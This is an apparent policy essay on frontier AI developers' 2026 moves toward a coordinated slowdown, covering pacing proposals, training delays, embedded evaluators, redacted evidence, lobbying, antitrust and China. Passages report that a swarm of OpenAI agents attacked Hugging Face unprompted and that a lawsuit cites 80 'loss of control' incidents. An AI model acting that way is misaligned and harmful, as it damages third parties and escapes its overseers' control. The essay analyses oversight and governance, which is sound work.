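Hobbes warned against judges who stand to gain from their own verdicts, and a developer that judges itself more careful than its rivals is in that position. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic published its June call for the option of a coordinated slowdown while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. It had reportedly filed confidentially for the offering only days earlier, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

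The company's conclusions suit its interests, though the timing doesn't show that it was insincere. A leading company keeps its place if everyone pauses and can go on growing if nobody does. Pausing alone would hurt it most, and it thinks that option would achieve least. The reasoning may still be correct, because the company's interest in the conclusion doesn't affect whether rivals would fill the gap. But outsiders have good reason to ask for more evidence than they would need from a neutral party.

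A company's sacrifices are one kind of evidence that it is sincere about its mission. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the near term, but says that at other times it does not. Such sacrifices do not show that the company's safeguards are adequate or that its presence makes its rivals safer.

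Anthropic has also put checks on its own judgement. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy normally decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. When a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report. For its most capable models, the company must also seek an outside review if it has removed important information from the published report. The trust approves the choice of reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. The reviewers publish their opinion, but they have no power under the policy to stop a model.

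An outside reviewer who sees only Anthropic's records can judge whether its safeguards are good, but not whether they are better than OpenAI's. To support the stronger claim, the reviewer would need the same access to every leading developer, as well as an estimate of how the others would behave if the careful one were gone, which no company's records contain.

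## What have AI developers done to reach an agreement, and is it enough?

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. By the end of November, the heads of four leading developers had endorsed the idea, and Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed some of their own training. But no agreement limited how fast any of them could develop AI.

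### From the letter to the White House accord

Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

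He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

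The other two steps depend on the first, because a developer cannot rely on a rival's promise to slow down unless there is some way to check that the rival is keeping it.

Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to let evaluators in. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If the four men meant what they said, they were in an assurance problem, where each wanted to slow down if the others would, but a chief executive who planned to keep racing could have said the same things.

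OpenAI paused part of its training in August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it later said came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Reuters reports that, after internal safety tests, OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

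On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to independent assessments of their safety controls. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see. The accord also deals more with oversight than with speed, so a company could honour it and still race its competitors.

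### Two statements on one day

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), the delay was meant to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run it, and to improve its alignment with what people intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

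Anthropic also began an experiment to address recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The wait gives people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the wait. The effect could be large. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If each had counted as a major advance, a 90-day wait would have been longer than the gap between them. Anthropic could still have trained new models, but it would have had to do its capabilities research with an older one.

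He also proposes that the law include compulsory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, embedded evaluators, and a power to block models whose safeguards do not match their capabilities.

The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and said these limits could rise as safety methods improve. They also proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and they asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

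### Have they stated their terms?

The philosophical arguments about the duty to seek an agreement suggested five tests. A party should state the terms on which it would limit itself, accept checks, avoid working against an agreement, hold back until one is reached, and make a real sacrifice.

Anthropic has stated more specific terms than OpenAI. It has named a number of days for a waiting period, and the law would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile account of the second essay, points out that Amodei named no bill, sponsor or committee for the waiting period.

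It is also unclear what Anthropic would do if everyone were willing to stop. In June the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined. Without an answer, other companies and governments cannot tell whether Anthropic wants a pause but lacks partners, or does not want a pause at all.

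OpenAI's statement set vaguer terms, with no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and decided to publish its own results even though they are commercially sensitive. A week earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

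A shared measure would help define a limit, but it could also speed up the race by showing each company how close its rivals are. So publishing the numbers is most useful if the thresholds follow soon.

### What can the evaluators see?

In negotiations over access, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to people who spoke to Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

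Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic would pay Accenture directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. In October, Anthropic gave employee-level access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They received company laptops, office space and tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

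OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming four outside groups. The terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, differ from METR's terms at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| **Subject** | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them |
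| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Free discussion only with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| **Publishing** | No company veto, but Anthropic may ask to remove a few kinds of information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| **Redactions** | METR may describe them and say whether it thinks them justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

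The other three groups have narrower tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and plans to test the company's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

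None of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR that only two seem free to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired said they worried it was retreating from its promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the voluntary programme but thinks it falls short of what Altman pledged in September.

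OpenAI therefore behaved much like a typical conditional cooperator, following Anthropic but giving slightly less. Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI, but it might not have done so alone. OpenAI tied its assessments to the White House accord and was under pressure over the Hugging Face attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company that same week, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

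Anthropic's more generous terms may still not be enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Those examiners also report to an agency that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

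*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first major report on the speed of Anthropic's AI R&D, shows how hard it can be to publish evidence. In it, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. The assessment was separate from the embedded programme and began before it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, arguing that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would show other companies how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the post in which he made this argument.

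This is a reasonable worry, because the facts that best show the danger may also be the most useful to a rival. In Gan's model, publishing everything at once is best only if every laboratory does so, and Anthropic could not count on the others. Letting a government agency read the redacted evidence in confidence would avoid the dilemma.

### What have they asked Congress for?

A company that publicly calls for limits can also work privately to weaken them. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only when there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics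 said these rules included parts of a California law that Anthropic had endorsed in 2025.

Within days, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the wording on state law. By 30 November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules.

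The draft's power to stop models only when disaster is imminent could not control the pace of development, and a weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws would have made an effective agreement harder to reach. Anthropic's later position is much better in this respect. The draft doesn't prove that Anthropic was working against an agreement, since a company may ask for what it thinks Congress will pass. For both Anthropic and OpenAI, what their lobbyists support in the next Congress and how they spend money on politics will be better evidence than their policy documents.

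### Did anyone slow down?

The companies kept releasing models throughout the autumn. The dates of Anthropic's releases come from Tech Trenches and those of Google's from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026):

| Step in 2026 | Releases that followed |
|---|---|
| **12 September:** Amodei calls for pacing | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| **September:** OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Google's Gemini 4 models from mid-October |
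| **26 October:** Anthropic tells investors that it has delayed training | Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November |

Google therefore does not seem to have held back its own releases in response to its rivals' restraint, although Hassabis had supported the call to slow down. But release dates are a poor guide to the pace of training, because a company may finish training a model long before releasing it. Anthropic has also put some general releases on hold until it is better at detecting misuse.

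METR measured progress more directly and found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times). About 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from the company's use of AI. METR's report shows that Anthropic had not slowed down by late October, but METR finished its work before the delayed training run was due to start, so it could not measure what the delay achieved.

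The delay looks small compared with that acceleration. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at twice the old rate but loses six weeks of progress in a year, it will make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92. That is still about 77 per cent more per year than before. This calculation overstates the delay's effect, because smaller research projects continue.

Critics also doubt that outsiders can tell whether the delay happened. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and was going to use its computers for later stages of training anyway.

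Other commenters reply that Anthropic made further sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work, and that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. The company had also disclosed the delay in its investor prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. These are good reasons to believe that Anthropic postponed something, but weaker evidence that it would have trained faster without its safety concerns. METR's embedded team could examine the earlier plans and confirm the start date, which would answer most of the objection. It could also check whether staff keep to the 14-day hold, since Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

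### What did restraint cost?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of its lead. He estimates that Chinese models are usually no more than 6 to 12 months behind, so the same delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Anthropic would still be ahead in either case, though a series of such delays could remove its lead.

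Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, despite the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had listed them on 19 November in an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Tech Trenches says that Anthropic has repeatedly issued warnings in the same weeks as its product launches and fundraising, but admits that it cannot prove anyone timed them. It also notes that MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes on the day of the essay. Funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

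The listing weakens the essay as evidence of sacrifice, but the delay came first. Anthropic had reported it on 26 October among the risks to its business, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Amodei also said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, probably giving up much of a several-month lead. If that is accurate, it was a larger sacrifice than the six-week delay.

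OpenAI probably lost something by pausing too, but it had its own reasons to stop, since its agents had attacked another company. The pause is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back for everyone's sake, though it still reduced the risk while it lasted. If investors turn out to reward caution, restraint will be weaker evidence that a developer is sincere, but it will be easier for rivals to copy.

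### A cartel, or a law?

A joint slowdown could suit the leading companies well, since each would keep its place and worry less about being overtaken. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier developers would let incumbents set the terms and shut out competitors. A company that has just raised $81 billion can afford testing, resident evaluators and a 90-day wait, but a newcomer near the frontier would have to meet the same requirements with far less money.

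American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a private pact to delay new models might break it. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

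Antitrust law is therefore a good excuse for not signing a private agreement on the pace of development, but a much weaker excuse for not seeking a public agreement, because American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition. Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proposals on the same day. They could endorse a single bill, with thresholds high enough to exempt small companies and an agency to decide when a model crosses them.

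A law would also answer the complaint that companies should not set the pace for everyone else. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Le Pogam replies that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators honest, though they would have the power to turn off any leading model. That danger calls for courts, clear procedures and published reasons, but it isn't a reason to leave the decision with the companies, which are also unelected. Mowshowitz worries that a company that wanted to evade compulsory risk reports could probably write one that satisfied the law and revealed little.

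### Washington and Beijing

President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the September call for a slowdown. Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Without the president's support, a federal waiting period would need enough votes in Congress to override a veto. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and notes that calls for restrictions are growing, so the companies may have a better chance in 2027. In the meantime, states can act unless Congress stops them.

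China's reply was just as discouraging. It called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", Alberto reports, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of governing AI. The suspicion is understandable, because although Amodei wants to coordinate with authoritarian governments eventually, he also wants to restrict the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown. Those restrictions may protect the lead that allows the United States to slow down, but they also give Beijing little reason to see the third step as an offer between equals.

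China's refusal is a stronger excuse for continuing to develop AI than for rejecting any delay. Gan calculates that a country six months behind needs a year to catch up. A six-week pause, or even a single 90-day wait, is much shorter than that, although waiting after every model would add up.

Antitrust law, Trump and China are much of the reason the companies have no common limit on how fast they develop AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic could each be more open without a rival's consent or a new law. Most of OpenAI's staff are not allowed to talk freely to the evaluators the company invited in, and the public has only Anthropic's word for when it had planned to start training.
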